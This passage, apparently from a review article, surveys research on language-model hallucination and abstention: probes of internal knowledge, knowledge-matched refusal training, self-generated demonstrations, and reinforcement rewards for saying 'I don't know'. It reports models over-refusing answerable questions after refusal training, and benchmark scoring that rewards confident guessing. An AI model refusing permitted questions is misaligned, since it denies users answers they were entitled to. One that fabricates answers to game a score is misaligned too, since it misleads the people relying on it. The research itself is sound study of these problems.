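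So they also looked for a signal about the answer. Leaving out refusals, they compared the activations of Gemma 2B's chat version just before right and wrong answers. The direction that best separated the two was more active before wrong answers. In ordinary text, it responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation". It would distinguish a random wrong answer from a random right one about 73 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. That is useful but leaves many errors undetected. The test used new subjects of the same types as those in the search, so it doesn't show how well the direction would work on other types, such as drug doses or court cases.

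Familiarity with names doesn't help a model tell that it is guessing when every name in the question is well known. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which person it was. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose wrongly in between 2.5 and 37.2 per cent of cases. For many of these errors, the model correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts. It had the knowledge but failed to apply it, and checking whether it recognised the names would not have caught the error.

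### Right answers that a model never gives

Sometimes a model's internal state favours the right answer while its output favours a wrong one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers collected the model's most probable answer and 1,000 random samples, then added the correct answer if it was missing.

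The researchers defined a model's knowledge of a question as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They could then compare scores based on the model's output with those from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number. These are Gemma's scores for six candidate answers:

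| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

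The probe did better than every output-based score for all three models and all four types of question. Its average relative advantage was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples.

Familiarity with the subject's name can't explain these rankings, because the name is the same for every candidate answer. The probe is also unlikely to be measuring only an answer's probability, since an answer that never came up in 1,000 samples would then rank near the bottom. It could still be responding to how well known a candidate company or author is. Its training questions covered the same four relations as the test, so its accuracy could drop on other relations.

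A good ranking of answers isn't enough to decide when a model should abstain. In the Volvo example, the probe scored even the best answer below 0.5, so a cutoff at 0.5 would have rejected both correct answers. Choosing the sample the probe scored highest raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

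The result also suggests that some of the facts classed as unknown in the earlier fine-tuning experiments, after 170 failed attempts, may have been in the model all along. Schulman's argument still applies to them, because training a model on an answer it can't retrieve rewards guessing just as much as training it on an answer it doesn't contain.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in much larger models without looking inside them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed the model the original passage up to where the answer appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its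 first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts by this test, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they answered immediately. Part of this gap arises because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at one completion task, but as recalled only if it passed all four questions. Facts from Wikipedia are also more likely to be stored, since developers are likely to include it in their training text.

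The difference between popular and obscure pages is harder to attribute to the definitions, since both groups had the same tests. Obscurity affected Gemini 3 Pro's recall much more than its storage. The model had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6 per cent in the first group and 63.3 per cent in the second.

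Reversing a question had a similar effect. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. But when the questions were multiple choice, none of the 13 models did worse in the reverse direction, so they could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

The models seldom declined to answer when recall failed. Fewer than 5 per cent of all responses were partial answers, refusals or answers that could not be checked. The prompts asked only for an answer, so this figure does not measure how often the models would abstain in conversation.

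### Does thinking first help?

Many recent models can reason in writing before they answer. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment, models designed to do this recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't stored. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent of all the facts.

Reasoning helps even with questions like the one about Oasis, which have no intermediate steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two causes by experimenting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reasoning they could switch on and off. First, they replaced its reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of short factual questions rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent, and on another from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. A single "Let me think"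 helped less, so the model was benefiting from the extra computation. On the first set, the benefit declined when the filler ran beyond about 2,000 tokens.

The other cause was that recalling related facts made the answer easier to retrieve. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. This worked better than filler of similar length. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered correctly when given a list of the first nine, but named the seventh when given only filler.

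The model can also invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact by giving it to the same model with web search switched on. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4 per cent of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Hard questions probably cause both kinds of error, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. As with snowballing, the model treats something it has made up as information.

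Reasoning about every question takes a lot of computation. Calderon and colleagues point out that to reason only when necessary, a model would need to recognise when its immediate answer is unreliable. It would also need to notice when it invents facts while reasoning. When Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each attempt using web search and kept only the attempts whose facts all passed, accuracy rose from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on the first set and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on the second. Because the check relied on web search, this doesn't show that the model could have found the false facts from its own knowledge.

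## Can demonstrations teach a model to say it does not know?

Goldberg argued that supervised training can't avoid teaching a model to guess. A demonstrator would have to write "I don't know" for exactly the questions the model lacks answers to, and nobody knows which those are. Later in 2023, two groups of researchers tried to get around this by questioning the model first and then fitting the demonstrations to its answers.

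### Ask first, then write the demonstration

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, accept that they can't observe a model's knowledge directly, so they go by how often it answers correctly. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Put each training question to the model several times. Yang and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters 8,000 trivia questions, ten times each.
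2. Compare the answers with the correct one. The share that is right is the model's expected accuracy on that question.
3. Use the results to decide which examples get a correct answer and which get "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on the resulting examples with the ordinary imitation loss.

Suppose the model gets a question right three times out of ten. In the simplest version, called Absolute, one right answer in ten is enough for the question to count as known, and the model trains on one of its own correct answers. The Confidence version adds a phrase about how sure the model is before the answer. Multisample keeps all ten attempts as separate training examples and replaces each of the seven wrong ones with an apology for being unable to answer.

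With seven refusals among ten examples, the loss is lowest when the model refuses with probability 0.7. Yang and colleagues tested the models on their most probable response. A model that had learned the Multisample data perfectly would therefore refuse whenever its chance of being right was below about a half, whereas Absolute sets the bar at one in ten. Multisample should refuse more often, and it did:

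| Training | Refused, of questions it couldn't answer | Refused, of questions it used to get right | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| None, but the prompt allows refusals | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| The correct answer to every question | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence, expressed in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

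The last column includes responses that express doubt but still contain the right answer.

The model trained in the ordinary way, on the correct answer to every question, never learned to refuse, even though it could hardly have known roughly a quarter of those answers. It also did worst on another 1,000 questions, all of which the original model had answered correctly. Its accuracy fell to 87.7 per cent, while the models trained with refusals stayed at about 96 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that training beyond the model's knowledge taught it to hallucinate, as Schulman had predicted. But the model used to get these facts right, so interference from the new facts could also explain the drop.

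Goldberg's premise is therefore too strong, at least for short questions with a known answer. Developers can put most of the refusals in useful places by having the model attempt each question ten times, without a complete list of what it knows. Kang and colleagues' control with randomly placed refusals had shown that the placement matters.

### The price of a refusal

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used a cruder measurement, asking a base model each training question only once. If the model answered correctly, they kept the answer. If not, one version of the method replaced the answer with an expression of ignorance. They trained on ParaRel, a set of factual questions such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of, and separately on MMLU's exam questions.

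After this training, LLaMA-7B answered 44 per cent of the ParaRel questions on topics it had trained on, and got 86 per cent of those right. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 64 per cent accuracy on all the questions. The comparison looks less favourable when both results are shares of all questions, with every answer from the ordinary model that wasn't right counted as wrong:

| LLaMA-7B tested on | Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
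|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, topics from training | Ordinary | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| ParaRel, topics from training | With refusals | 37.9% | 6.2% | 55.9% |
| ParaRel, new topics | Ordinary | 43.4% | 56.6% | 0% |
| ParaRel, new topics | With refusals | 19.5% | 8.6% | 71.9% |
| MMLU, subjects from training | Ordinary | 33.3% | 66.8% | 0% |
| MMLU, subjects from training | With refusals | 4.4% | 5.1% | 90.4% |

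On familiar ParaRel topics, the refusals removed 30 wrong answers in every 100 questions, but also 26 right ones. This is a good trade if a wrong answer does much more harm than a refusal, as it might in medicine, but a poor one if a wrong answer does no more harm than a refusal, as in a quiz. The model was nearly useless on MMLU. The larger LLaMA-13B did better, answering 43 per cent of the same questions and getting 57 per cent of those right.

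Out-of-date labels may explain much of the lost accuracy. Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B answered 37.8 per cent of the familiar ParaRel questions correctly, almost exactly the same share as after training with refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 63.7 per cent, perhaps because the model learned what form of answer to give or which answers were common. The model could therefore have learned to answer many of the questions it initially got wrong. But the labels were based on what it could answer before training, and training on them kept its accuracy at about that level.

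Another problem is that the wording of the refusals can make them false. Zhang and colleagues drew them from a list of 16 phrases that includes "It is impossible to know" and "There is no public information available". When they asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, the model with ordinary training answered "Lyon", and the one trained with refusals answered that it is impossible to know. Both answers were false, since he is known to have died in Paris. A demonstrator could have avoided the false refusal by writing "I don't know".

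The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer in every example and appends "I am sure" or "I am unsure". When the model is unsure, the user gets both a guess and a warning. But the model still trains on answers it didn't know, and if it memorises one of them, "I am unsure" is no longer accurate for that example.

Both groups needed the correct answers to grade the model. Zhang and colleagues also tried doing without them, by asking each question ten times and measuring how much the answers varied:

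u = −Σ_a p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer a. Ten identical answers give u = 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or 2.30. The method marked the more uncertain half of the questions "unsure". It usually ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as grading by correctness did. But it treats an error that the model repeats every time as knowledge, and it marks half the questions "unsure" no matter how much the model knows.

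Meta used a similar measurement in training Llama 3, a released model family. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a procedure that takes a passage from the pretraining data, has Llama 3 write a factual question about it, samples Llama 3's answers without the passage, and has Llama 3 judge them. The resulting demonstrations encourage the model to answer when it knows the answer and refuse when it is unsure. Because the passage contains the answer, nobody has to supply one. A fact's presence in the pretraining data doesn't establish that the model knows it, since models often fail to recall facts they have stored. Meta also added a limited set of human-labelled data on sensitive topics where the pretraining text is often contradictory or wrong. Sampling answers can't correct these cases, because a model that has learned a popular falsehood repeats it consistently.

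### Training on the model's own answers

An alternative to teaching refusals is to have the model write the demonstrations itself, so that they contain only what it could have produced. To test this, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and asked both copies for biographies of 183 other people, without documents.

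| Biographies by Llama 2 7B | Share of facts correct | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The model trained on more accurate demonstrations was less accurate. The documents are hidden information in the earlier sense, because the writer of the demonstrations had them and the fine-tuned model didn't. The difference was only two errors per biography, which is weak evidence by itself. Direct preference optimisation, in which the researchers marked biographies written with documents as better than those written from memory, caused a much larger drop. The share of correct facts fell to 23.5 per cent, with 34.9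 errors per biography.

It may seem odd to train a model on its own biographies when most of the facts in them are wrong. But a model's own samples barely change what it believes. If it gives 1931 a probability of 40 per cent as somebody's birth year, then about 40 per cent of its samples will have 1931, which is the frequency it already predicts. Written with ∇ for the direction in which training moves the parameters, the average push is

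Σ_y P(y) ∇ ln P(y) = Σ_y ∇P(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. In practice, the push isn't quite zero, since the model wrote its biographies after seeing worked examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning teaches it to write that way without them. Training on unselected samples can therefore teach a format while leaving the existing rate of fabrication roughly where it was. To lower the rate, developers have to select among the samples or relabel them.

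For general instructions, Lin and colleagues combined human answers with the base model's own. They used the base model's answers for instructions that called for facts, such as a request for a history of coffee, and human answers for the rest, such as a request for a story about a pig going to the moon. A model sorted the 3,200 instructions into these two groups. With Llama 2 70B, training only on human answers gave biographies with 21.1 correct and 26.8 wrong facts on average. Training on the combination gave 19.9 correct and 19.5 wrong, and an AI judge rated the resulting model's general answers slightly higher. On another set of knowledge-heavy instructions, however, the share of correct facts hardly changed, at 54.4 per cent with human answers and 54.2 with the combination.

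### Correcting text the learner wrote

Demonstrations made in advance don't show how to continue from a mistake that the learner makes but the demonstrator wouldn't. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the learner generate an answer. A teacher, usually a stronger model, then computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position in that answer, and training moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method is "on-policy" because the training text comes from the learner's own way of choosing tokens, which is called its "policy". Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, by contrast, used an earlier copy of the learner as the teacher to protect old facts.

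When does this beat plain copying? Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, give a mathematical answer for a teacher who makes random mistakes. At every step, the teacher acts like an ideal expert with probability 1 − η and otherwise follows some noise distribution. The learner wants to match the ideal expert, without the noise. Let H be the number of steps in the task, N the number of candidate policies and ε the error the learner may make. When the expert always has one right action and the noise is known, the number of demonstrations needed for plain copying is, up to a constant,

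log N / (ε (1 − η)^(H+2))

which grows exponentially with H. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no method of learning from fixed demonstrations can avoid exponential growth. With corrections on the learner's own text, a number of rounds of order

H² log N / (ε² (1 − η)²)

is enough.

If the teacher slips on 5 per cent of steps, the factor 1/(1 − η)^(H+2) grows from about 190 for a task of 100 steps to about 150 billion for one of 500, while the factor H² grows only 25-fold. Copying does badly, for example, in a task where one slip spoils everything after it, because only about 0.6 per cent of 100-step demonstrations contain no slip, so hardly any show what to do at the end. A teacher who corrects the learner can comment on the last step whenever the learner gets there, and each comment is right 95 per cent of the time.

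Sriraman and colleagues trained small networks to add 31 numbers by learning from either a noisy or an error-free teacher. The noisy teacher had a 20 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step, and after its first mistake it wrote only random tokens. With this teacher, plain copying and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions. The researchers' own variant, in which the learner always writes its most probable token, reached perfect accuracy. With the error-free teacher, plain copying learned fastest, which agrees with an earlier theorem that copying is optimal if the teacher makes no mistakes and the learner can match it.

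The theorems don't cover a teacher who knows more than the learner, which is the case that leads to fabrication. If the answer is a single token, such as a year, the learner has written nothing before it that the teacher could correct, so the teacher gives the true year, as in an ordinary demonstration. Correction could help more after a wrong year, if the teacher recognises the mistake and shows the learner how to withdraw it. But a language model acting as teacher may continue as if the year were true. On-policy distillation teaches the learner about the situations it gets into, but unless somebody also checks what the learner knows, the teacher has no reason to write "I don't know".

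### Changing the loss or selecting the data

Measuring a model's knowledge question by question is awkward for ordinary instructions, because a single answer may contain dozens of claims. SEAL and NOVA (both 2025) and PRISM (April 2026) are attempts to build some of this measurement into ordinary fine-tuning.

NOVA drops unfamiliar examples. To find them, it has the model answer each prompt ten times, then checks how well the answers agree and whether the demonstrated answer matches the most common group. SEAL keeps the examples but adds a rejection token to the vocabulary, so the model can assign probability to that token instead of to a demonstrated token it has no basis for predicting. Another loss term penalises rejecting tokens the model could have predicted. During generation, SEAL uses the rejection token's probability to steer the model away from risky continuations.

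PRISM, by Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), changes the loss on individual claims. A preprocessing stage splits each demonstrated answer into facts, gives each sentence a risk score r between 0 and 1 according to how poorly supported it is, and passes a high score on to sentences that depend on it. For a token in a factual claim, training then adds a penalty proportional to

−r ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated token. The ordinary loss pushes p up, and the penalty pushes it down, most strongly when the model is nearly certain.

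The penalty applies only if the demonstrated token is the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability fell from p to p(1 − r), where r is the risk and the other tokens share the difference in proportion. Suppose the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.1. A risk of 0.5 would move them to 0.4 and 0.3, so the penalty applies, but a risk of 0.7 would move them to 0.24 and 0.38, so it doesn't. By this formula, a claim with the maximum risk of 1 never gets a penalty, because its token's probability would fall to zero. The rule is meant to stop training from favouring an arbitrary alternative, but it exempts the least supported claims. PRISM also has no "I don't know" option, so it lowers the model's confidence without teaching it to abstain.

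Xu and colleagues ran all three methods on the same data, using prompts from real users and answers from DeepSeek-V3. The table shows average scores on three factual tests:

| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SEAL | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 74.0 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 71.4 | 67.2 | 72.9 |

PRISM did best each time, but its gain was half a point on the smallest model, where two of the four penalty strengths that Xu and colleagues tried scored below ordinary fine-tuning. They also changed some details of SEAL and NOVA, so the originals might do better. More importantly, the two question-answering tests gave the models five retrieved passages with each question, and the third test checked whether the output agreed with a supplied text. The scores therefore mostly measure how faithfully a model uses a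 source, not whether it fabricates without one. They also don't show how often the models abstained.

### Refusing for the wrong reason

A model can learn to reproduce the refusals in its training data without relying on whether it can answer the question. If most of the questions it failed were about cup finals, then "refuse questions about cup finals" fits the demonstrations about as well as "refuse when the name is unfamiliar". Training can separate the two rules only with an example where they differ, such as a question about a famous final that the model can recall. A model can also rely on a question's phrasing, like the one that could name lignite but said it didn't know when the question began with "Do you know".

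Tests on new material gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which could not have been in their model's training data. The Absolute version refused only 34 per cent of them, but Multisample refused 86 per cent, so it had learned something more general than a rule about trivia. On Natural Questions, however, Multisample refused 24 per cent of the questions the model had answered correctly before this training, compared with 16 per cent on trivia. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reports that supervised training for honesty often generalised poorly in its experiments.

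High refusal rates on impossible questions can also be misleading. LLaMA-7B trained with refusals declined 99.5 per cent of questions about things that don't exist, such as the lifespan of an invented animal called the Leogoteo, compared with 21 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. But the same model refused 72 per cent of the ParaRel questions on new topics, all of which had answers, so at least some of its refusals on the impossible questions may come from a general reluctance to answer.

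Long answers are even harder, because a refusal applies to the whole response. If a model knows a footballer's clubs but not his birthday, it should write the biography and leave out the date. Neither R-Tuning nor Yang and colleagues' method trains this, since their demonstrations are short answers or complete refusals. Becker and colleagues came closer by training only on claims the model knew, but their most careful model still refused to write many biographies at all.

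### Are these methods still imitation?

By the definition used so far, most of them are. R-Tuning, *Alignment for Honesty* and the supervised part of FLAME all raise the probability of a target text with the usual loss. What changes is where the target comes from. An ordinary demonstration depends on the question and on what the demonstrator knows. A knowledge-matched one follows a different rule:

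target = the correct answer, if the model's expected accuracy is at least τ
target = "I don't know", otherwise

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

The original problem was that the learner had no access to what the demonstrator knew. Under this rule, the right response depends instead on whether the learner itself can answer, and its activations carry some information about that, such as the signals for known and unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found. The model can therefore lower its loss by using this information, which ordinary demonstrations never reward. This may be why the model that Gekhman and colleagues trained on relabelled data stayed at 61.8 per cent accuracy on the questions it answered, even after 50 passes.

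Even a modest human expert could not write such demonstrations from his own knowledge. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early Anthropic paper, had already noted that imitating a seemingly humble and honest expert isn't enough to make a model honest.

Goldberg was therefore right about demonstrations that people write without reference to the model, but not about supervised training in general. His argument does not apply to methods that let the model answer and check the result, a step he associated with reinforcement learning. These methods usually check only once, before training starts, and the ParaRel results suggest that the labels can quickly go out of date. A developer can question the model again after each round of training and rewrite the demonstrations, but this requires sampling and grading thousands of answers each time.

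## Does reinforcement learning remove the problem?

Relabelled demonstrations depend on a check of the model's knowledge that quickly goes out of date. Reinforcement learning repeats the check throughout training, because the model writes its own answers and a scorer grades them. Schulman and Goldberg saw this as the solution. A model may at first make up answers and get a few right by luck, but most will be wrong, so making things up will score badly in the long run. The model should therefore learn to answer when it knows and abstain when it doesn't.

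Goldberg also argues from learning theory that because demonstrations contain only positive examples, a careless demonstrator can leave a learner with a wrong rule by omitting the examples that would expose it. A learner who can try out answers and is told when some are wrong doesn't depend on the demonstrator's choice of examples. For instance, a model can see a thousand correct film titles without getting any evidence against the rule "always supply a title", but a bad score for one invented title gives it such evidence.

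Goldberg also mentions two difficulties. If a model never writes "I don't know", the scorer has no abstentions to reward, so he suggests first using supervised training to teach it to abstain sometimes, as Kang and colleagues later did. The model may also learn to abstain too often. To prevent this, he suggests giving correct answers a high score, abstentions a fairly low one and errors a strongly negative one, though he admits that this balance is hard to get right.

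### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining earns nothing. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

p − k(1 − p) = (1 + k)p − k

points from answering. This is positive only if

p > k/(1 + k)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answering pays above | Expected points at p = 40% | Expected points at p = 80% |
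|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Imitation training taught the model to draw a year at random for the woman whose birth year it puts at 1931 with 40 per cent probability. Under reinforcement learning, the model does best to say "1931" if k is below two thirds and to abstain if k is higher. The demonstrators' knowledge no longer affects the best choice, which for a given k depends only on the model's own chance of being right.

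Nobody has to tell the model what p is. If it has an internal signal that separates familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, it earns more reward by answering the familiar ones and declining the others than by treating them alike, so training strengthens that policy. Without such a signal, the model can do no better than answer all the questions or none of them, depending on its average accuracy. Reinforcement learning can connect a signal to the model's output, but the penalty alone doesn't supply the missing facts.

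Developers can also move the threshold by rewarding abstention. If abstaining earns r points, answering has the higher expected reward only when p exceeds (k + r)/(1 + k), so with no penalty for errors the threshold is r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing this reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination across several models and datasets. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a different reward for each question, for models that search for information. The method first measures how often an earlier version of the model, trained without abstention, gets each question right, then gives a larger reward for declining the harder ones. Like relabelling demonstrations, this requires measuring the model in advance, though a penalty that varies during training adjusts the reward as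 the model changes.

### What InstructGPT measured

InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, is the best-known early test of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reader challenged Goldberg with a chart from its paper, in which models with only supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than models with reinforcement learning. This appears to be the opposite of what Schulman and Goldberg predicted. Another reader replied that the chart pools models of different sizes, and that the paper's appendix shows the advantage of supervised fine-tuning only for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, where it is small.

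*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports hallucination rates for "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where the output should contain only what is in the input. InstructGPT added information that wasn't there 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Goldberg's argument doesn't cover such tasks, so the figures don't show whether reinforcement learning makes a model more or less likely to invent a birthday. They do show that it doesn't automatically reduce every kind of unsupported statement, and the paper reports that InstructGPT still made up facts.

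### When wrong answers cost nothing

With k = 0, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Suppose two models know the same facts, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. A test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", will rank the guesser higher. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field grades its models this way, and found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined do so. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still place an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with invented details. Letting a model search the web doesn't change the incentive, since guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails.

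Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. This is the threshold formula solved for k, so a target of 50 per cent means a penalty of 1 and a target of 90 per cent a penalty of 9. (They list a penalty of 2 for 75 per cent, but their formula gives 3.) Several school and university entrance exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers. Stating the target matters because, unless a model is always right, it cannot score best under every possible penalty without being told which one applies. Kalai and colleagues would add targets to the main benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests, which they expect developers to neglect as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

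A benchmark doesn't alter a model's parameters by itself, so the argument depends on developers choosing training methods to do well on benchmarks. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test how much fabrication results from it. Scoring affects training more directly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual way to train models to reason at length. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, and the right-or-wrong score is the reward.

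Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement finetuning affects abstention. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems and tested them on questions that have no answer. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30 per cent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards. Refusals fell in all four models and on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Shi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's 2025 documentation for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini as evidence that such models hallucinate more than models without this training.

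They then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which o3-mini had written using methods such as deleting a key fact or making a condition vague. For these, only "I don't know" earned the reward.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary problems only | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary problems only | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10% unanswerable |
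|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, refused | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Unanswerable factual questions, refused | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| MATH-500, correct | 72% | 72% | 43% | 40% |
| AMC 2023 contest, correct | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

A much smaller maths model hardly responded to the 10 per cent mixture and needed 30 per cent. The larger models' refusals carried over to factual questions such as where all aliens are located, although the training data contained only maths.

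The reward used by Shi and colleagues gives credit for "I don't know" only when nobody could answer the question. If a problem has an answer that the model can't find, declining scores 0, the same as an error, so guessing remains the better choice. The reward therefore doesn't quite teach models to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, which is what Shi and colleagues conclude they learned. The tests with answerable questions were also all in maths, so a model that had become reluctant to answer factual questions of any kind would have scored just as well. The experiment does show that right-or-wrong rewards can remove a habit of abstaining and that a small change in the training data can restore much of it.

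### Giving abstention its own score

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) set k to 1, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. It used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method in which the model answers the same question several times. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable.

Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, giving six wrong answers and abstaining twice. If abstentions and wrong answers both score −1, all eight scores are the same and the model learns nothing from the question. If abstentions score 0 instead, the average is −0.75. The abstentions score above the average and the wrong answers below it, so the model becomes more likely to abstain.

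The average score in a group of eight is (right − wrong)/8. An abstention therefore beats the average when the group has more wrong answers than right ones. This is the same 50 per cent threshold, estimated from the model's current answers each time the question comes up. If the model improves at a question during training, its groups contain more right answers, so training stops pushing it to abstain on that question.

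Wei and colleagues used four sets of factual questions to compare several kinds of training. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answering from memory. The abstentions are calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
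| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Both methods that reward only correct answers eliminated abstention. Right-or-wrong reinforcement learning produced the most correct answers, but it also produced more wrong answers than the model gave before training. Training with the three-way score instead removed over two thirds of those errors and reduced correct answers by fewer than six per 100 questions.

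The third and fifth rows give the closest comparison between better demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Both models abstained on nearly half the questions, but the reinforcement-trained model got 31 per cent of all questions right, while the one trained on demonstrations got only 20 per cent. The reinforcement-trained model's abstentions were better placed, but part of the gap may come from damage to the other model's recall, since supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy even when it used no abstentions. The pattern held when the models could read retrieved documents. Llama then got 44.4 per cent right and 18.8 per cent wrong with the three-way score, compared with 52.2 per cent right and 47.7 per cent wrong with right-or-wrong scoring.

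These models still answered some questions they should have declined. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a model that followed the threshold exactly would be right on at least half of the questions it answered. On MuSiQue, a set of difficult questions that require several facts, Llama, answering from memory, was right on 8.2 per cent of questions and wrong on 16.0 per cent. It would have scored higher by abstaining every time. In the same experiment, Qwen's overall share of correct answers fell from 22.7 per cent before training to 18.6 per cent after it, so the method doesn't always preserve what a model can answer.

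### Rewarding honest confidence

Abstention discards an answer that might have been useful. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model give its best answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and q. This penalty is called the Brier score, and forecasters have long used it. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

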